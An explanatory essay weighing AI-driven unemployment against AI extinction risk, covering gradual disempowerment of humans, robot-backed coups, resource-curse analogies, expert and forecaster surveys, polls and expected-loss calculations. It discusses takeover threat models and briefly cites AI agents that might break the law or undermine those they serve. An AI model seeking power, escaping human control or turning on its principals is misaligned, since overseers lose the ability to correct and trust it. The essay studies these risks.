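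The best argument against this conclusion is that job loss could threaten survival through hunger, without a war or a hostile machine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they can't afford food, even when there is plenty of it. Sen found that during the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, the food supply was only slightly lower than usual, but rice prices had risen far beyond rural labourers' wages. If machines did all the work and nobody shared the proceeds, most of humanity could be in the same position as those labourers, with no harvest or recovery to wait for. A few owners and their families might survive. Cappelen and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe if the population stayed tiny for thousands of years.

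Job loss could lead to mass starvation in principle, but only if much else went wrong too. People without jobs could still grow food and build houses for one another, as they did before there were employers, if they had land. They could also vote for a tax of one-ninth, or take what they needed by force. Horses could do none of these things, and their owners decided how many of them to breed. For billions of people to starve beside fully automated farms, somebody or something would have to keep them off the land and ignore or defeat them for years. Losing their jobs might weaken people's power to prevent this, but they would starve only if they lost that power as well as their wages.

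## Can losing economic usefulness lead to losing control?

Mass unemployment would not by itself leave people helpless, because they could still vote, protest or refuse to obey. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these powers, like wages, depend on people being needed. If machines could replace people as workers, officials and soldiers, people might lose their income and their influence together, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

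People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also by being necessary to them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

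### The economy

Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it and the customer earns money from other work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers' pay makes up about 60%. If AI did the work, most of those wages would stop, and so would much of the spending that gives companies a reason to make things for people.

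Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a situation in which people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people buy 70 of every 100 units the economy produces. If output then grows tenfold and their consumption only doubles, they buy 140 units out of 1,000, so their share falls from 70% to 14%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Food might become unaffordable even if films and games were almost free.

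Employers would have reasons to adopt AI quickly. A human worker comes with payroll taxes, a minimum wage and safety rules, few of which apply to AI. People would also stop preparing for jobs they expected to disappear. If fewer students trained as accountants, the resulting shortage would give firms another reason to buy AI.

A person can lose influence without losing a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If those teams win business while their human members mostly go along with the AI, important work could gradually move away from what people value, and employment figures wouldn't show it.

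Past changes in the labour share give this argument little support. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites evidence that the share fell by about five percentage points in companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012, and puts the historical pace at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Even at 0.2 points a year, a 60% share would take 300 years to disappear. The paper also models a ten-point rise in automation, equal to 50 to 100 years of past change, as an illustration, not a forecast. The argument therefore depends on AI being very different from earlier machines.

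A falling labour share doesn't necessarily hurt workers either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised countries, technology that lowered the labour share would raise wages. The risk it identifies is that democratic governments may become less stable if workers own little of the capital.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and stories as competing to spread from person to person. An idea that badly harms its followers usually spreads less well, because they are the ones who pass it on. The Shakers, an American religious sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have only a handful today. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful idea might keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed in it.

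One small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did very little harm, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that machines can help a pattern of behaviour persist.

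Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the research note on the industrial explosion, is unconvinced. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that if people still have most of the money, they will remain the main audience, so makers of films, news and games will have to please them. He also argues that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. This is some protection, but culture also shapes what people want. Tobacco companies made smoking look glamorous for decades, and many customers willingly bought cigarettes. Culture has the least evidence behind it of the argument's three parts.

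### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to run the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A country that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights.

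AI could also weaken citizens' influence while elections and parliaments carried on as before. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign decisions while computer systems determine which choices are feasible. For example, a minister might ask for three energy plans and be free to choose among them, but the system would offer only plans that put data centres first.

People can hand decisions to AI without permanently losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how they might lose these. Institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the skills they would need to check the AI, and eventually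 nobody can challenge it. This sequence is theoretical, but the loss of skills has a familiar parallel in people who find it harder to navigate on their own after years of using satellite navigation.

### How one decline could speed up another

Influence in one system can harm another as well as help it, so people may not be able to rely on a healthy state to rescue them from a bad economy, or on voters to rescue them from a bad state.

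| System | Why it needs people today | How its decline could affect the others |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and buy most of the products | Companies with more money and fewer workers lobby governments and pay for persuasion |
| Culture | They create ideas, pass them on and pay attention to them | People who come to think human control is outdated stop voting to protect it |
| State | They pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons | Governments stop protecting the income and free speech of people they don't need |

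Remedies for job loss can move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves much of the economic problem, but citizens whose taxes used to support the government now depend on it for food. People whose only income is a state payment have to be more careful about annoying the authorities than people who can live on their wages.

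Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes things worse. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites smashed new machines that threatened English textile workers, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The influences in the table could also work in people's favour. For example, angry voters could elect a government that taxes AI and funds independent news. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because the United States, China and the European Union govern AI very differently.

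Jedlička is right that the decline would not be automatic. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why each system might get worse, but they can't show that these would outweigh the resistance. Their best reply is that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. The Luddites only partly support Jedlička's argument, because the British government sent soldiers against them and the machines stayed.

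### What robots add

AI that can only do desk work leaves a lot of power with people who do physical work. They grow food, drive lorries, guard prisons and carry rifles, and they can refuse to follow orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. This check does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government found other units that would go.

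Kulveit and colleagues explain that soldiers and police restrain a government because they can disobey orders, and can overthrow the government or let others do so if it treats their families and neighbours too badly. Software alone already weakens these restraints, because it can watch far more people than human spies can and may identify the organisers of a protest before it begins. But people still have to make the arrests. Robot police could do that too, and they would have no families or neighbours whose treatment might turn them against the government.

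Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person involved in planning a coup has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%.

With 20 people in charge of a robot army, it is about 82%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the humans who control the most advanced AI as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

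The robots might belong to companies rather than the government. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which employees of robotics companies gradually become more loyal to their employers than to their country, because the companies' machines could protect them as well as an army. Employees who disagree leave, so those who remain are increasingly hostile to the government.

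*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. A machine can only imitate loyalty, so AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime they serve. That should probably worry a dictator, but a robot army that turned on its commander wouldn't necessarily be better for everyone else, since it would still be armed and misaligned.

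Most of this is still some way off. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Until robots can repair one another, a ruler who relied on them would also need human mechanics, who could also refuse. The danger grows as robots take over the last jobs in which a refusal would matter.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens to work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future of fully capable AI with countries that depend on oil or minerals. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' power by voting or rebelling. A ruler with oil revenue has less need of the money citizens bring in, and so has less financial reason to build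 schools. Economists use the term *resource curse* for the poor results that often follow. Binder makes the same comparison and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

Oil income doesn't always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle took the money. The comparison is a little unfair because Oman began exporting oil in the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea produced little until the 1990s, though Equatorial Guinea still had plenty of time to build clinics by 2010.

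*The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think Oman's rulers spent so much on welfare because they feared a revolt. This makes Oman a less comforting example than it first appears, because a ruler who funds welfare to prevent an uprising may stop once he has drones that can defeat one.

Norway has done much better. Its state investment fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. It is one of the richest and happiest countries in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, honest courts and a critical press long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

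That is good news for rich democracies, where advanced AI may well arrive first. The evidence is limited, though, because oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on most people's work, but no country has yet tested whether they can survive when nobody's work is needed.

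AI also differs from oil in ways that make the comparison understate the danger. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to educate people for whatever comes next. Oil states also need people to run their ministries and armies, and AI and robots could eventually do both. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that figure approached Norway's 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75%, it would be a sign that governments needed workers less.

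### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most arguments about AI and extinction involve a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this *decisive* risk and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each car journey emits very little but all the emissions together can change the climate permanently.

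Job loss belongs mainly to the accumulative kind of risk. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, attempts at a universal basic income have fallen short, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Her scenario also includes four other kinds of harm: manipulation, security threats, surveillance that destroys trust, and violations of people's rights. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to cooperate because nobody trusts anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

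In this story, unemployment makes the blackout harder to survive, though it doesn't cause it. A country where most people have savings and trust in their government could cope with weeks of disruption much better than one full of angry people who have neither.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy, which shrank by about 3% in 2020, was growing again the next year, so the pandemic is also an example of recovery. She explains quite well how separate harms could add up to a catastrophe, but is much less convincing about why nobody would ever rebuild.

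Kulveit and colleagues describe a different kind of gradual disaster. In Kasirzadeh's scenario society breaks down, but in theirs it may run extremely well, with rising output and very little crime, while no longer serving people. It is easier to explain why their disaster would be permanent, because thriving institutions, unlike ruined ones, can prevent people from taking back control.

### Would legal rights protect people?

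Davidson's main objection is that humans would still own the capital, so they would receive all income if AI systems earned no wages. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems did earn. Presidents and company directors would also keep their legal powers. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group of people. He guesses that outcomes in which everybody loses power, even though AI does what people want, are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

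Legal rights protect people only as well as institutions enforce them. A shareholder needs a court to recognise the shares and police to act on the court's decision. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost much of their power to factory owners. Formal powers can also lose their practical effect. British officials still act in the king's name, but he has hardly any say in what they do. This comparison only partly supports the argument that power can slip away unnoticed, because it took a civil war, a beheading and a revolution to weaken the monarchy.

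Pensioners are a better example for Davidson. Most no longer work or fight, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies. Losing economic usefulness doesn't immediately make people powerless. But pensioners live among workers who love them, expect to grow old themselves, and still have leverage over the state. If nobody had that leverage, pensioners would be in a much weaker position too.

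Davidson is probably right that a few people would keep control for longer than everyone else. But if they could never lose their position, the rest of humanity would be permanently disempowered, even though some humans were still in charge.

### Could everyone have an AI to defend their interests?

Davidson argues that if AI systems are honest and do what their users want, they will warn people about where events are leading. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could then agree to stop a race that threatened them all. He also thinks gradual problems leave people time to respond, with help from very capable AI.

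But companies and governments would have AI assistants too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company already faces a stronger legal team, though a clever lawyer can sometimes beat it. With AI, the side that spends more on computing might win much more reliably. A company's assistants would also share one goal, while millions of personal assistants would serve people who disagree with one another.

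Honest advice from an AI assistant helps most when the danger comes from people not understanding what is happening. An assistant could tell an unemployed driver exactly how a new law would hurt him, but it couldn't make the government need him again. Advice would be much more useful early on, while people could still act on it, but even then the loss of influence may be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Warning people in time requires deciding what to measure.

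Collective action has worked at least once. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They won because the studios still needed writers, so other workers have good reason to bargain while they are still needed.

### What if disempowered people live well?

Losing control might not be bad. Davidson notes that people are often selfish and short-sighted, and that AI with their values might make better decisions than they do. He thinks refusing to hand control to such a system could be a grave mistake.

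A patient can change surgeons, however, whereas people who had permanently given up control could not replace the system that ruled them if its values were slightly wrong or their own values changed. Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable life without control as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards what it cared about. Whether such a life is worse than being badly governed by other humans is partly a matter of values. It is far better than extinction, so estimates of the risk should count the two separately.

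### From disempowerment to extinction

Extinction requires a further step. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people with too little power would be unable to secure even food and shelter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and leaves people unable to afford to survive. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a very pessimistic personal estimate of a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover of control. He expected most of that risk to come from a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

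Keeping people alive could become very cheap relative to economic output. At $1,000 per person per year, this would cost about $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of world output today. If output grew a hundredfold and the cost stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.07%. Whoever controlled the machines would need to care only slightly about people to pay that. If a small group of humans were in charge, they would presumably also keep themselves and their families alive. Extinction would therefore require even the owners to lose control to AI systems or automated companies that placed almost no value on human life.

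The cost might rise, because farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and solar panels might compete for that land in a machine economy. Anyone who gave up even 0.07% might also fall behind if competition were fierce, though competitors often agree to limits when the alternative is terrible, and this would be a small share to give up.

For these reasons, the argument that disempowerment would lead to extinction is much weaker than the argument that full automation would lead to disempowerment. The extinction argument becomes stronger over long periods, because people without power would depend on the goodwill of whoever or whatever held it. Even a small yearly chance of losing that goodwill would add up over centuries, as small yearly failures of oversight would, and people would then have no way to defend themselves.

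## How do experts, forecasters and the public weigh the two concerns?

Researchers have no past cases from which to calculate the odds that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, so they ask people for estimates. Estimates for this century range from about one in a thousand to one in five. They vary because people disagree about AI, but also because the questions define disaster differently and cover different periods.

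### Twenty-four risks on one scale

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including job loss and graver dangers, on the same scale. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

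The experts did this under two assumptions. Under one, governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. Under the other, they adopted "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, which the researchers deliberately left vague.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
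| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Between 11% and 21% | 11% |

The range in the last row follows from two other results. The experts expected safeguards to reduce the harm from every risk, so the chance without safeguards must be above 11%. The trade publication PPC Land notes that dangerous capabilities and weapons had the two highest chances.

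"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. The misalignment row is closer, although it also includes lesser harms from systems with the wrong goals.

With safeguards, the experts' figure for unemployment is slightly higher than their figure for misalignment, but this is weak evidence that unemployment is more dangerous. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the two figures come from different groups. Of the 272 experts, 66 claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment and 125 in misalignment. The uncertainty is also large. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 27.5%, so a gap of two points means very little.

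The experts seemed to think that safeguards would help more with misalignment, roughly halving the risk, than with power centralisation. Retraining a faulty model does not change how wealth is distributed, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one expert who called inequality "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

### A million deaths or $100 billion

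The bigger problem with comparing 11% and 9% is that "catastrophic" could refer to different kinds of harm. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

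Lost wages add up quickly on this scale. One expert, whom PPC Land quotes, pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year spent a year out of work, the damage would already exceed $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm. By the same reckoning,

2,000,000 workers × $50,000 = $100 billion.

Two million people is slightly more than 1% of the American labour force. At a salary of $50,000, the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counted as missing would come to $75 billion a year, though nobody knows how many of them are missing because of AI. A fairly ordinary recession could therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody and ended after two years.

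The top level also has no upper limit and includes an "existential threat to humanity", so a disaster that killed a million people would get the same score as one that killed eight billion. The 9% for misalignment might therefore be mostly extinction risk or include hardly any. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that irreversible authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

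The experts disagreed sharply about misalignment in particular. Some thought today's AI has no goals of its own, while others thought the harm was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. The survey stopped at 2030, which leaves out much of what could threaten survival. Even Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, thinks it will probably arrive after 2030.

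The survey is useful for deciding which risks could do serious damage soon. It can't show whether job loss is as bad as extinction, because both get the same rating once they pass the scale's top threshold.

### Forecasters and AI specialists on extinction

Karger and colleagues asked participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament directly about extinction (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The participants were specialists in AI and other dangers, and *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting things like elections and wars. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them.

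*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) describes an eight-week debate that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in 2023. They chose 22 people who either doubted that AI was an existential risk or were very worried about it, and had them try to find out why they disagreed.

Later that year, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Most of them build AI rather than study its risks. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

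| Who answered | What the question asked | By when | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | 5% |
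| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by people being unable to control AI | No date | 10% |

The last two rows of the table show why all of these numbers should be treated with caution. Being unable to control AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so the answer to the last question should be no higher than the answer to the general one, but it was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two versions, but chance differences between random groups are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

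In the tournament, the specialists' estimate of the chance that AI would kill all of humanity was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than all of it. The superforecasters put the chances at 2.13% and 0.38%, and the specialists put them at 12% and 3%. This is consistent with Vermeer's view that killing the last few survivors would be very hard.

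These figures are far lower than those from the Delphi study, but the tournament's catastrophes were much larger. The death of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Superforecasters' record of good predictions is only a limited reason to trust them over the specialists here, because it covers forecasts a year or two ahead, not eighty. Both groups also greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to a 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

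That is a good reason not to assume 0.38% is the more sensible estimate. It doesn't show that 3% is right either, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be correct that it won't kill everyone. Specialists may also have entered the field because they were already worried. In the follow-up, accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of existential risk, so the track records don't show which estimate is better.

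Arguing did not close the gap either. Over the eight-week project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. But the two groups were much closer about the distant future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong, which Cotra and Lee also disagree about.

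Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers about work. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so these dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The questions were also about what machines could do, not how many people would be unemployed. The answers therefore give almost no guidance on whether there will be a jobs crisis in the 2030s.

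All the answers in the table come from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do a day's work, and the respondents may well think differently now. Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled within about a year.

Statements by individuals are more recent than the surveys but often vaguer. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The same year he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Employment records could prove the first prediction wrong by 2030, but the second is harder to check because it has no date and doesn't define "badly". It also comes from someone whose company sells AI. Together the statements show that one person can take both concerns seriously, but not how common that view is.

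### What the public thinks

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans said they were worried about human survival when polled. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a widely quoted figure, which Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* traced to a Politico poll about the odds of extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of people saw a "moderate risk". That phrase could mean a 2% chance of extinction to one person and a 30% chance to another.

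Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so fear for human survival is not the same as fear of an AI takeover.

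In March, the same pollster had found that 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among those born between 1997 and 2008, 81% thought so. The poll covered 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points.

The 73% and the 70% aren't directly comparable, because the first measures concern about extinction and the second measures what people expected to happen to jobs. Someone can be concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely. A closer match for the 73% is the share of workers who were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Only 30% were concerned, and 10% were very concerned.

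More people are very concerned about the end of humanity than about losing their own job, which seems odd. One reason may be that most people can imagine AI taking other people's jobs but not theirs, whereas extinction would include them. The questions were also asked six months apart, and the one about survival followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

A poll that asked what was *likely* got a much lower number. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on The Argument magazine's survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27% thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. That is far above the estimates of almost every expert group. Yet only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still put other issues first.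 They may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or they may have answered "likely" without much conviction.

Concern about AI ending humanity now also differs by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that in 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, at 42% and 45%. Since then concern has risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups have seen the same progress in AI, so the gap probably reflects which politicians and media they trust. Polls like these help predict what governments will do, but they are poor evidence of how large the risk is.

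### A likely harm against a permanent one

The usual way to compare a likely harm with an unlikely but much larger one is to multiply the size of each by its probability, which gives the *expected loss*. This requires measuring both harms in the same unit, such as the life-year (one year of good life for one person).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI puts 500 million people out of work for ten years, and that unemployment makes each of those years a fifth worse. The loss would be

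500 million × 10 × 0.2 = 1 billion life-years,

so the expected loss is half a billion. Afterwards, people recover.

Now suppose that AI kills everyone. About eight billion people are alive, with perhaps 40 years left each on average, so the loss would be

8 billion × 40 = 320 billion life-years.

On these assumptions, extinction has the larger expected loss if its probability is above 0.5 ÷ 320, or about 0.16%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

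Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If humanity would otherwise have continued at its present size for a thousand years, the total loss would be 8 trillion life-years. The next table shows the expected loss from extinction, in billions of life-years, at three of the probabilities people gave. It treats the sceptics' probability of existential catastrophe as a probability of extinction. The comparable figure for unemployment is 0.5 billion.

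| Probability of extinction | Future people count for nothing | They count one-tenth as much | They count fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1.2 | 4.1 | 30 |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 9.6 | 33 | 240 |

Unemployment is the greater concern only in the top left cell, for a sceptic who gives no weight to future people. In the bottom right cell, extinction is 480 times worse. This is why many people who work on existential risk don't think they need a high probability of extinction to make their case.

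But the size of the jobs crisis was a guess, and a larger one would change the comparison. If two billion people lost their work for 20 years, and each of those years was two-fifths worse for them, the loss would be 16 billion life-years and the expected loss 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, that is far more than the expected loss from extinction using the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, and close to the expected loss using the specialists' estimate. A crisis of that size would be much worse than the Great Depression, but it isn't absurd if machines can do nearly every job and governments fail to share the proceeds.

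Philosophers disagree about how much future people should count. Some hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who is never born doesn't miss anything. Others reply that by this reasoning it wouldn't matter if the present generation painlessly became the last, which seems hard to accept. Economists often discount the future. At 3% a year, a life-year 300 years from now would count for about one seven-thousandth of a life-year today. That rate is reasonable for comparing investments, but it is hard to explain why someone's suffering should matter less because they were born later.

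Counting future people as fully as living ones also causes a problem. If humanity could last a million years, extinction would outweigh the smaller jobs crisis even at a probability of one in 16 million. Nobody can tell that risk from a risk of one in 16 billion, so the arithmetic doesn't help much at that point. The argument for taking extinction seriously is stronger when it relies on probabilities like 0.38% or 3% and on the people already alive.

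The calculation also treats the two harms as independent, and they may not be. A world with half a billion unemployed people might be less able to agree on safety rules, or more willing to hand power to whoever promised order. If the smaller jobs crisis raised the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, that would add about a billion life-years to its harm, as much as the unemployment itself causes.

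## Do the two concerns compete for attention, and do they call for different policies?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Leading researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics soon complained that talk of extinction was distracting from harms AI was already doing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was diverting attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

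The opposite complaint is that debating jobs makes AI sound like an ordinary economic problem. Senator Sanders came close to saying this in December 2026. His prepared speech argued that the stakes go beyond the economy to human survival, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who agrees with Scholz will see little reason to spend much time on who should own the robots.

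### Do warnings about extinction distract readers?

Researchers have tested whether warnings about an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about a future catastrophe and about immediate harms, including biased decisions and job losses.

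People who had just read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. If the critics were right, the headlines should have reduced concern about immediate harms. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

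This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from reading them every week for years. And although a participant can be very concerned about ten things at once, a Senate committee that spends six of its ten hearing days on extinction has only four left for everything else.

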